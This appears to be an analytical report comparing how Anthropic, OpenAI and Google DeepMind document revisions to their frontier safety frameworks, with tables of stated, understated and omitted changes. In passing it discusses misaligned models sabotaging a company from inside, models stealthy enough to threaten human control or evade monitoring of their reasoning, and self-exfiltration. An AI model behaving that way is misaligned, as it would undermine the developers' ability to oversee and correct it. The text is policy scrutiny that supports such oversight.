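All three companies also refer to outside knowledge in more general terms, without connecting it to a particular change.

| Company's phrase | What readers can't tell | What would let them check |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, on version 3.0: "collaborations with experts across industry, academia and government" | Who the experts were and which changes they influenced | An expert's name, the date and text of their comment, and the company's reply |
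| OpenAI, in version 2: "external consultations" | Whom OpenAI consulted, and about which risks | A dated summary of the advice on one category, including any advice OpenAI rejected |
| Anthropic, in version 2.0: "inspired by safety case methodologies" | Which method Anthropic used and what it borrowed | The title of a standard or paper, and the rule that Anthropic based on it |

Anthropic's phrase would be the easiest to improve, because a clearer version wouldn't reveal anyone's identity. Google's framework links to a paper when it defines a safety case. Anthropic could have linked to one in its changelog too, and said that it borrowed the idea of making an affirmative case that a model is far from a threshold.

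Expert advice takes a little more work to document. Suppose a named psychologist objects on 3 June that a draft manipulation threshold would cover a doctor who persuades thousands of patients to stop smoking. The company publishes her comment and replies that it has limited the threshold to changes that cause harm. It adds that it rejected her second suggestion, a numerical cutoff, because it doesn't trust the available tests. Readers can then judge the objection and the reply, and ask other psychologists whether the company was right about the tests.

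METR's November 2026 review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report comes closest to this. The reviewer is named, the review is public and dated, and an Anthropic co-founder responded to the question of what the company had redacted. But METR reviewed a risk assessment, not a proposed policy change. Anthropic's account of version 3.1 credits comments from unnamed readers and has the same gaps as the phrases in the table.

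Companies have good reasons to leave some experts unnamed. A government official may not have permission to comment publicly, and a specialist in biological weapons may not want strangers to know about their expertise. Some advice is classified, probably including much of what OpenAI would hear from the US national security officials it plans to consult about nuclear risks. Experts may also be more candid in private, and some refuse to be named because readers could mistake their advice for an endorsement of the company.

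These reasons are strong for weapons and for the details of a company's security, but much weaker for the definition of manipulation or the structure of a safety case, which academics debate openly under their own names.

A company can also describe advice without identifying the adviser. Akbulut and colleagues say that independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics helped them choose the eight manipulative tactics that most threaten a person's ability to decide freely. They don't name the experts or say how many there were, but readers can see which fields the advice came from and which decision it affected. A company could usually also give the number of experts and say whether any of them disagreed without putting anyone at risk.

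## Changes defended by argument, clarity or convenience

For 37 of the 44 changes in the three companies' logs, the company claims no supporting evidence. It defends 25 of these with an argument about how harm could happen, a remark about clarity or a practical reason, and gives no reason for the other 12.

Some changes don't need evidence. A company that rewords an ambiguous phrase only has to show that people could read it in two ways. Other changes depend on a quantity, such as how likely an employee is to steal a model or how close a competitor is, and an argument for one of these changes is incomplete if it leaves out that quantity.

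### Insiders and the ASL-3 Security Standard

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 Security Standard need not stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the argument for this change. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model don't significantly affect the risk.

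The first step is questionable because one theft can reach as many people as a jailbreak. An employee who copied the weights could post them online, and anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without filters. Anthropic couldn't take the weights back, whereas it can patch a jailbreak. Theft therefore matters less only if it is much rarer, or if thieves would usually keep the model to themselves. A government probably would, since it has little to gain from helping strangers make weapons, but an employee with a grievance, or one who sells to a criminal group, might not. Anthropic uses the same argument for both kinds of insider, although it fits the state's agent much better.

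Judging the second step requires numbers, because a small group can account for much of the risk if its members work with the weights every day. A reader would need at least a rough idea of how many employees could carry out a theft, what would stop them, and how long a typical jailbreak stays open before Anthropic closes it. The entry gives none of this information. Anthropic would be unwise to publish some of it, but knowing how long jailbreaks usually stay open would be of little use to a thief.

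If the argument were sound, it would undermine rules that Anthropic kept. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic says the danger from such a model generally comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside and doesn't depend on stolen weights. If so, that danger is no more a reason to guard the weights against outside hackers than against employees, yet Anthropic still required protection against the hackers.

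The exclusion probably rests on an unstated premise about difficulty. A company can lock strangers out, but it's much harder to stop skilled employees who need access to do their jobs. That would be a legitimate reason for the exclusion, but it is a judgement about what the company can manage, and the entry presents the exclusion as a conclusion about the threat.

In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for an insider threat programme, internal barriers that limit what any one person can access, and simulated attacks that included insiders. If it had run those simulations by May 2025, their results were the obvious evidence to cite.

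The missing evidence is more noticeable because Anthropic narrowed the standard at most two and a half weeks before first applying it. In version 2.2 the company still wrote that all its models needed only the ASL-2 standards, and it later dated the activation of its ASL-3 safeguards to May 2025. Staff preparing for the launch may have noticed that the wording covered attackers nobody had meant to include. They may also have found that the company couldn't meet the standard as written. Anthropic could have settled the question by stating whether its controls on 13 May satisfied the old wording.

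The definition still matters because in version 3.4 Anthropic treats its ASL-3 protections as the minimum for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic addresses insiders again at a higher threshold, when AI dramatically accelerates research. It recommends that a developer then be able to argue that even malicious employees with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends controls that would bind the chief executive. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone.

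### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion in April 2025 rests mainly on its definition of severe harm, which covers mass casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that swung a national election by deceiving voters might kill nobody and cause little financial damage, so it would fall outside the definition however well it worked. Experiments could not change the conclusion for harms like this, so a critic would have to dispute the definition itself.

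For other harms, the conclusion depends on facts. If a persuasive model helped fraudsters take $1,000 from each of 200 million people, the total loss would be $200 billion, which is on the scale OpenAI has in mind. Only evidence can show whether fraud could grow that large or persuasion could set off violence that kills thousands.

Two of OpenAI's other criteria may support its case better than severity does. One is that the harm could not be caused with the tools of 2021, but fraudsters already had call centres and mass email then. The other is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and a fraud that takes months to spread gives banks and police time to respond.

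The best argument against OpenAI's position is that persuasion may do its damage slowly if, as Akbulut and colleagues suggest, slight harms add up across a society. A rule based on immediate or irreversible damage will tend to miss such harm until it is well advanced. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion causes harm on this scale, which supports OpenAI's decision not to set a threshold yet. But a company can study a danger without setting a threshold for it, as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons and self-replication.

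OpenAI's point that many of persuasion's problems need society-wide solutions applies equally to biological weapons. Protection against an epidemic depends on hospitals, vaccines and the companies that sell DNA, yet OpenAI still tracks biological capabilities. A developer can worsen a problem it can't solve alone, so the need for society-wide solutions is no reason to stop measuring a capability.

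Anthropic left persuasion out of its policy for a different reason than OpenAI. In a footnote to version 2.2, it recognised the potential risks, said it was consulting experts, and judged that it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Better research could remove that obstacle, whereas under OpenAI's reasoning even a very good measurement of persuasive power would make no difference unless it also showed deaths or enormous losses.

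### Anthropic's argument about competitors

The most consequential argument in the three companies' records is Anthropic's case for version 3.0, in the introduction to its policy. Anthropic argues that keeping its old promise to pause if its safeguards fell short could leave the world less safe, because a careful developer that pauses alone leaves the least careful ones to set the pace and loses its own ability to do safety research.

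The premise that the overall danger depends on every developer is hard to dispute, but the rest of the argument depends on circumstances. A leading company would probably lose little ground during a two-week pause but might lose its place at the frontier during a two-year one. A company that stops training can also keep studying its existing models, so the harm to its safety research depends on how much of that research needs the newest models. Anthropic estimates none of these effects. It admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

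In a GovAI analysis that gives their own views, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they think the problem is real and largely accept Anthropic's justification. They also give a second reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very burdensome measures or even pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare this, which could have misled the public about the risk. This is a good argument, and it doesn't rely on forecasts about competitors, but it applies to any rule with burdensome consequences, including the ones Anthropic kept.

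Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception makes the rewrite a smaller change than it seems, but also harder to justify, because Anthropic could already respond to the situation it feared and needed to explain why the exception wasn't enough. One reason, according to the GovAI analysis, is that a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the danger, even when it was adding a lot.

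The biggest change was to the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place. In an appendix to version 3.4, the company says it will often lack this information.

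The argument about competitors also applies only to measures that would set a company back significantly. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy models above a certain level. Neither would put the company far behind its competitors. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it believes that companies can't solve the problem separately. As a check on misuse of the argument, Version 3.4 requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if comparisons with other developers play a major part in a decision to go ahead.

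Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because of the pause commitment. They became more positive because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company won't keep. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so readers who thought the old promise was firm will probably see a greater loss.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic is merely responding to a race that others are running. In October 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relayed Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which included the abandoned commitments, deals for $500 billion in computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Neither list settles whether the pause commitment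 would have made the world safer, but Calvin's shows that Anthropic helps set the pace of the race it describes.

Events in 2026 also test Anthropic's forecast that competitors would carry on regardless. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Supporting a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, so this evidence weakens the forecast only a little.

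### How Anthropic's threshold for automated research changed

An edit clarifies a rule without changing it if the rule still gives the same result in every case. Anthropic made such an edit in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it wrote that it may pause development even if none of its commitments requires it to. The company could always have done this, so the edit changed no obligations.

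The threshold for automated AI research is a harder case. Anthropic described its changes to this threshold as clarifications in version 2.1 and, with some qualification, in version 3.1.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2, lower level | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | One employee's job |
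| 2.1 and 2.2, upper level | Dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| 3.0 | Compressing two years of progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.1 | Replacing all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the rate of progress | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
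| 3.4 | The same two routes | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |

Version 2.1 changed the framework's substance as well as clarifying it, because the two levels it created had different requirements. At the lower level, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard and write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals. At the upper level, it had to meet at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect model weights against theft by states.

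In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced both levels with one threshold that, according to GovAI, matched its working definition of the old upper level. Anthropic removed the lower level two weeks after saying that it was becoming difficult to rule out. The change also removed the requirement to write an affirmative case, although Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis. Anthropic has since acknowledged in the policy that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

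#### The 81-fold example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the threshold was about the progress of AI, not the productivity of researchers. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would raise the year's gain to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The example also shows why doubling researchers' output isn't enough. If computing power still triples but researchers make two years' worth of algorithmic improvements in one year, the total gain is 3 × 9 = 27, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. Reaching 81 with the same growth in computing power would require a 27-fold improvement in algorithms, or three normal years' worth in one.

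The distinction between productivity and progress has proved important. The Indian Express reports that in METR's November 2026 investigation, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Over roughly the same period, an index of the company's benchmark scores grew only 1.9 times as fast as before. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be far too high, but it would have to be six times too high for the productivity and progress readings to give similar answers.

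Anthropic's claim to have clarified its meaning is believable on this point, because version 3.0 was about "AI progress". But version 3.1 also changed the standard of comparison from AI progress in 2018–2024, which people can look up and argue about, to the progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, which nobody can observe. In the changelog, Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold but doesn't specify them.

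#### When AI offsets a slowdown

Version 3.4 clarifies how the new standard applies when AI tools only offset a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might limit a developer's effective scale to threefold growth in a year without AI tools, while AI tools speed up its research enough to restore the normal ninefold growth. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the developer makes two years of progress at the slower pace in one year. That is double the rate expected without AI, so it satisfies the first part of the test in version 3.1.

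In version 3.4, Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest rate it has observed without significant AI help, sustained over at least three generations of models. If that rate is ninefold a year, the developer would need 81-fold growth a year and falls far short. The same facts can therefore give different answers under the two versions. Anthropic also tightened the test's final condition, which in version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. In version 3.4, greater acceleration has to seem likely.

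Anthropic argued for this change rather than calling it a clarification. It said that progress will stay steady if a slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting the help from AI. An argument is the right kind of support here, because steady progress shouldn't trigger a threshold meant for runaway self-improvement. The argument is weak where it assumes the slowdown will last. If the slowdown came from a chip shortage that then ended, AI tools that had been holding progress steady would start to speed it up, and the developer might cross the threshold with little warning. Judging whether a slowdown will last requires data on chips, power and spending.

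The developer in this example would also depend on AI for much of its research, which would give a misaligned model more chances to do damage. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models in that position, so it still addresses this danger despite the narrower definition.

#### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

METR's measurements suggest that Anthropic's progress sped up overall, whereas in the case Anthropic had debated it stayed level. The Indian Express gives METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration since October 2025 as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

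An estimate of 1.9 with an interval that includes 2 can't show whether Anthropic has crossed a twofold threshold. The estimate also depends on which models are counted. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding the latest unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI tools during the earlier baseline period, so a comparison with a world without AI might show a larger increase. thezvi also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report alongside the policy and thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold.

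Anthropic reached the same conclusion on different grounds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company amended its share-offering documents to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

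The policy allows this because the test covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The changelog does not explain the word "expect", which let the company act on a forecast before the measurements were clear. Anthropic must get an outside review if its Risk Report covers a model above the threshold and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The threshold also determines when Anthropic's commitments about competitors apply.

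### Changes made for convenience

In version 2.1 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It wrote that keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds don't naturally come in levels. This argument has some merit, because a model no longer has a single next level. Since version 2.0 the levels have described sets of safeguards, and a model can need stronger security without needing stronger filters.

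But Anthropic could have kept the useful part of the promise by defining tests for each higher threshold in advance. It still needed such tests, because under version 2.2, when it upgrades a model to the ASL-3 safeguards, it must carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model doesn't need ASL-4. A company that writes this test before it sees the model has fewer chances to adjust the test towards a convenient answer. The replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever Anthropic upgrades its safeguards, doesn't have this advantage.

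Version 2.1 took effect on 31 March 2025, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May, so the old promise would have come due within about two months. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding work, since teams about to apply a rule are the most likely to notice its faults. But a company that cites complexity just before a deadline should show that it tried to do the work and explain what went wrong.

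The rule in version 3.4 that a Risk Report's coverage may stop up to 30 days before publication needs much less support. Company accounts also close some time before they are published, because nobody can check a description of something that keeps changing. A report may therefore omit a model from its final month of preparation. Anthropic limits this gap by separately requiring itself to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

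The gap of three to six months between reports matters more than the 30 days for drafting. Anthropic's August report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had also finished training Models 3 and 4 by the time METR published its review in early November. Even with no drafting delay, the August report would not have covered those models.

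Anthropic's decision to guarantee unredacted reports to only 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, is harder to judge. Simple arithmetic supports its concern about sensitive information in a growing company. If each reader had a one in a thousand chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 200 readers and 86% with 2,000. The one in a thousand figure is invented, but the risk rises with the number of readers at any realistic value.

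This reasoning is in tension with the insider exclusion, where Anthropic argued that a small number of employees makes little difference. The two positions are compatible, since anyone who can read a document can leak it and very few people can steal a model's weights. But both depend on how many people have access and how likely each is to misuse it, and Anthropic gives neither figure.

The employees also act as a check on the company. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a public report omits so much that it needs an outside review, and Anthropic notes that employees who have read the full version can object. Two hundred people are plenty for this if some of them didn't work on the report and are willing to disagree with it. But Anthropic sets only the number of readers and doesn't say who chooses them. Explaining how they are chosen would support the change more than any data on leaks.

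### Changes without a reason

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report at any time, regardless of the models' capabilities. This power is important because reviews are compulsory only under narrow conditions. However, the review may be private, so the public might never learn its findings.

Few readers will demand evidence for a change that strengthens oversight, but a reason would still have been informative. The Trust may have asked for the power because it was dissatisfied with a report, or Anthropic may have offered it in response to criticism. By mid-March, about six weeks before version 3.2, Williams and Freund had written for GovAI that independent review happened only under narrow conditions. Anthropic doesn't mention their criticism, and its web page repeats the changelog's sentence almost word for word.

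A brief reason can leave readers with little to examine. The single clause on the novel weapons threshold in version 3.3 implies that the old wording didn't capture what was intended, but doesn't explain how.

Google DeepMind gives no reason for five of the six changes it lists for version 3.1. The glossary and the descriptions of risk management and internal governance don't need one, because they add information without loosening a rule. The new Tracked Capability Levels do need a reason, which the company gives elsewhere in the framework.

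Google's merger of the misalignment domain with the AI research domain also needs a reason. In version 3.0, Google's misalignment thresholds were only illustrative, but it had procedures for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. From the list alone, a reader can't tell whether misalignment now comes under the firmer procedures or has become a less visible part of a broader category. Google may well have had a good reason, because a model that does much of a company's research also has the most opportunities to undermine it. Google's researchers made a similar connection when they announced version 3.0.

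## Changes the records omit or understate

A company can give reasons or evidence only for the changes it lists. Companies leave some changes off the list and describe others with labels such as "clarify" or "more detail", from which readers can learn little about how the rule changed. Finding both kinds requires comparing the old and new documents.

### Comparing the documents

The method is to match each rule in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one, then check the newer version for rules the older one lacks. A difference counts as substantive if it could alter which models cross a threshold, what the company must do, who decides, or whom the company must inform. Rewording without such an effect doesn't count, and neither do new examples or headings.

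Each change then gets a mark based on the company's change log:

- **Stated:** a reader of the log would learn that the rule changed, and roughly how.
- **Understated:** the log has an entry on the subject, but a reader would not learn this from it.
- **Omitted:** the log has no entry on the subject.

OpenAI understates a change to its rules on safety drills. In the beta version of its framework, it said its Safety Advisory Group would call for drills, with once a year as the recommended minimum. Item 10 of Appendix A in version 2 gives drills lower priority, so a reader would expect fewer of them, but the rest of version 2 has no rule on drills.

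The comparison covers OpenAI's only revision and Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, the only update for which Google DeepMind lists changes. For Anthropic, it covers seven changes between versions 1.0 and 2.0 described in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) by Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' commitments. He picked the passages he wanted to comment on, so Anthropic's figures aren't comparable with the others.

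| Revision | Changes of substance | Stated | Understated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 23 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (Stein-Perlman's passages) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

One coder classified the changes, and dividing them more finely would alter the totals. A few disagreements over classification would not reverse the result for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since each company states fewer than a third of its changes.

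### OpenAI's beta and version 2

OpenAI states seven of the changes, including some unwelcome ones. It lists the removal of persuasion, the demotion of nuclear and radiological capabilities, and the move of replication and long-range autonomy to research categories. It also states its new criteria, its safeguard guidelines, its two kinds of report and its new way of checking safeguards. This table lists the other sixteen changes.

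| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | Appendix A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for release | Risk of "medium" or below, after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Understated |
| Fine-tuned models | Test versions trained for each kind of misuse | Fine-tune for tests if OpenAI will release the weights | Understated |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | No rule | Understated |
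| A rival's unsafe release | No rule | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions | Understated |
| Board's role | Receives documents without asking; has a say on who joins the advisory group | A board committee can require reports; leadership appoints the group | Understated |
| Tests during training | Include whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | Omitted |
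| Independent audits | Outside auditors check evaluations and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Omitted |
| Unknown dangers | A continual search for new categories | Periodic review of the categories | Omitted |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to the advisory group, leadership and board | No monthly report | Omitted |
| Proposals to change the framework | Include a summary of evidence for and against | The advisory group reviews them and makes a recommendation | Omitted |
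| Biological and chemical thresholds | High if experts can develop a novel threat; Critical if anyone can create a known one | Novel threats count only if highly dangerous; no separate rule for "anyone" | Omitted |
| Critical threshold, cybersecurity | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Omitted |
| Critical threshold, AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold efficiency gain | A superhuman researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Omitted |
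| Evidence of alignment at Critical | Dependable evidence that the model won't start critical-risk tasks uninstructed | No specific rule | Omitted |
| Publishing results | No explicit rule | Required for major deployments | Omitted |
| Reports of violations | No explicit rule | OpenAI tracks and investigates them | Omitted |

Thirteen of these changes loosen a rule, raise a threshold or replace a fixed duty with discretion. They may be justified. A monthly report may have been a poor use of time, and outside testing aimed at the riskiest releases could achieve more than routine audits. But a reader of Appendix A would have no reason to ask whether the changes were justified.

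The other three changes make the framework stricter, and one of them bears on OpenAI's Astra model. Under the beta's wording, a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software, or could carry out novel attacks by itself from a high-level goal. A test could hardly confirm that a model met the first criterion. The new wording requires flaws in many well-protected systems, which is close to how OpenAI described Astra's abilities in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI left this edit out of its record of changes even though it reflects well on the company, which suggests that carelessness or lack of space explains some of the gaps.

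The change most relevant to evidence is that version 2 drops a rule for amending the framework. In the beta, OpenAI required any team proposing a change to submit the new text with a summary of the evidence for and against it. That rule still applied while OpenAI was drafting version 2. If staff followed it, OpenAI has summaries of the evidence for some or all of the changes in Appendix A, which cites no evidence. The beta made these documents visible to the board and within the company but did not promise to publish them.

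#### The limit on releasing models

OpenAI says it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because neither played an operational role. That is fair for "low", but "medium" was the highest level at which the beta allowed deployment, so removing it changed the deployment rule.

Before version 2 of OpenAI's framework, a "medium" rating for biological and other weapons meant that a model gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. If a model was more dangerous than that, OpenAI had to add safeguards until the remaining risk was medium or lower. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and company leaders make the final decision. OpenAI described this as "stronger requirements" when it announced the new version. That description has some basis, because a Safeguards Report must explain how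 each danger could arise and how well the protections work. But version 2 does not specify a level that the remaining risk must fall below.

News coverage made the change sound larger than it was. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps, after previously ruling out anything above "medium risk". But the old limit applied to risk after safeguards, so the beta framework also let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below.

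Fortune added that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one. Version 2 does extend the rule on rivals to Critical models, but the rule permits OpenAI only to adjust its safeguards, and only if the company judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### The claim about fine-tuned models

Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for updating its framework but objected that it had cut back its promise to test fine-tuned models without listing the change in Appendix A.

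Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could fine-tune a model on specialist material to make it more useful for that purpose. A developer that tests only the model without fine-tuning may therefore miss abilities that an attacker could bring out with modest effort.

The texts support Adler on the substance. The beta's promise didn't depend on how OpenAI planned to release a model. In version 2, OpenAI says testing should match the access that attackers are likely to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do if it released the weights. Item 6 of Appendix A describes this as "more detail" on OpenAI's approach. The item does say that tests should approximate the high end of "expected" attempts by attackers, but few readers would infer from that one word that OpenAI had narrowed a promise.

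Two other passages in version 2 make the cut smaller than it first appears. OpenAI still tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it accepts that this may require a separate variant, but it no longer promises to train the model to be better at the dangerous task. OpenAI also lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can bring an existing model back under the framework, so it should test again before giving customers that ability.

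The main remaining gap is theft. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them, whatever access OpenAI meant to give. OpenAI's security controls may not close this gap, because they become mandatory when a model reaches the High threshold, and a weaker test is more likely to place a model below it.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler publicly. It has a partial defence, since it introduces Appendix A as covering only the "key changes". Whether this change was a key one depends on how much fine-tuning adds to a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI could have shown this by publishing results for the same model with and without fine-tuning.

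### Google DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1

Three of the six items on Google DeepMind's list clearly identify substantive changes: the tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the merged misalignment domain, and the higher security level. The glossary and the description of governance add material without changing a rule. The remaining item, "more detail on our risk management process", covers three changes that affect what Google must do.

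| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Google's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessing a new version of a model | If it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better | Only if Google also believes the gain could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable | Understated |
| First external release | Risk assessment required | Google may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases | Understated |
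| After a model sets off an alert | Google may add further assessments if the model is far from the threshold | Google may also move the alert threshold | Understated |
| Misalignment that monitoring can't catch | An illustrative threshold | No threshold | Omitted |
| Yearly duty | Update the framework | Review the framework | Omitted |
| Internal use of models that speed up AI research | Rules cover large-scale use | Rules cover high-risk use | Omitted |
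| Conditions for accepting risk | Given as examples | Given as requirements | Omitted |
| Tampering with model weights | Security rules for misuse cover theft only | Rules also cover unauthorised modification | Omitted |

Google narrowed its rule on reassessment between versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 3.0, it explained that it would reassess a stronger model because greater ability might have undermined its earlier case for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, it made that explanation a second condition for reassessment. If a new version of a model is much better at programming but Google still thinks its earlier case holds, Google can now stop after a lighter check, whereas under the old rule the improvement alone called for a further assessment.

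The practical difference may be small, because version 3.0 already let Google avoid repeating steps when an earlier assessment was still appropriate. The new text describes the lighter checks much more fully, so "more detail" is accurate but incomplete. Some of the added detail consists of exceptions, which a reader would not expect from that phrase.

The exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, lets Google skip the test only if the appropriate governance body would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a threshold. This is a reasonable safeguard because it assumes the worst test result.

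Google kept the lower of the old misalignment domain's two levels almost word for word, although its list of changes suggests that the whole domain moved into the merged one. That level covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to threaten human control. Google also gave it real consequences, including periodic risk assessments.

Google dropped the higher level, which covered models that could threaten human control even while people monitored their written reasoning. That level was only illustrative and required no safeguards, so removing it did not end any obligation. But in version 3.1 Google still gives monitoring of a model's reasoning as its example of an additional safeguard, and it no longer defines the point at which that monitoring would stop working.

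The change to internal use could bring some uses under the rules and exclude others. Five engineers using a model to build security systems would probably now be covered, while thousands of employees using the same model for routine work might not be. Google defines the new term in the glossary, which looked like the least important item on its list of changes.

Google also left a stricter edit out of its record of changes. Version 3.0 gave the conditions for accepting the risk from a dangerous model with the words "for example", so Google could in principle have relied on something else. Version 3.1 keeps the conditions but drops those words.

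One further edit is not included in the count because it changes a claim rather than a rule. Google previously wrote that it believed its process could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models that posed unacceptable risk, but it dropped the word "reliably" in version 3.1.

### Anthropic's 2024 rewrite

Stein-Perlman wrote mainly about whether the new policy was weaker, and less about whether Anthropic had admitted it. The changelog openly describes four of the changes he raised: the longer testing interval, the end of autonomous replication as a threshold, the new threshold for AI research, and the replacement of specific safeguards with general goals. Two others do not fall under any of its eleven headings.

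One such change is to the exception that let Anthropic loosen its own rules. It first covered an extreme emergency, and later covered a competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. The duties attached to the exception changed too. Anthropic had promised to consult governments and present its case publicly as far as possible, and in version 2.0 it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the new exception was fine, but he wanted Anthropic to plan a much louder warning, such as an estimate of the deaths per year its own models might cause.

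The other change is a narrower aim. Stein-Perlman points out that the first policy was about containment, which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, while the second was about security against thieves. He adds that this made little difference at ASL-3.

#### The replies from Anthropic

An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy answered some of the criticisms in the comments. The longest exchange was about how often Anthropic must do a full assessment. Version 2.0 has Anthropic "routinely" check whether six months have passed since the last one. Stein-Perlman wanted a plain promise of an assessment at least every six months, which the employee thought the policy already made. Stein-Perlman replied that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic could check at five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven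 and a half. He objected because loose wording makes it harder to say what a company has promised, though he did not expect Anthropic to exploit it.

The employee also corrected the statement on Anthropic's web page that there was little risk it had seriously underestimated its models. Stein-Perlman quoted Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 3, in which the company wrote that it expected to have drawn out substantially less than the model's full abilities. The employee explained that the shortfall was significant, but that the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing would probably not have shown it crossing them. This claim is more careful than the one on the web page, which Anthropic had not changed by May 2026.

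#### The charge that Anthropic changed a rule early

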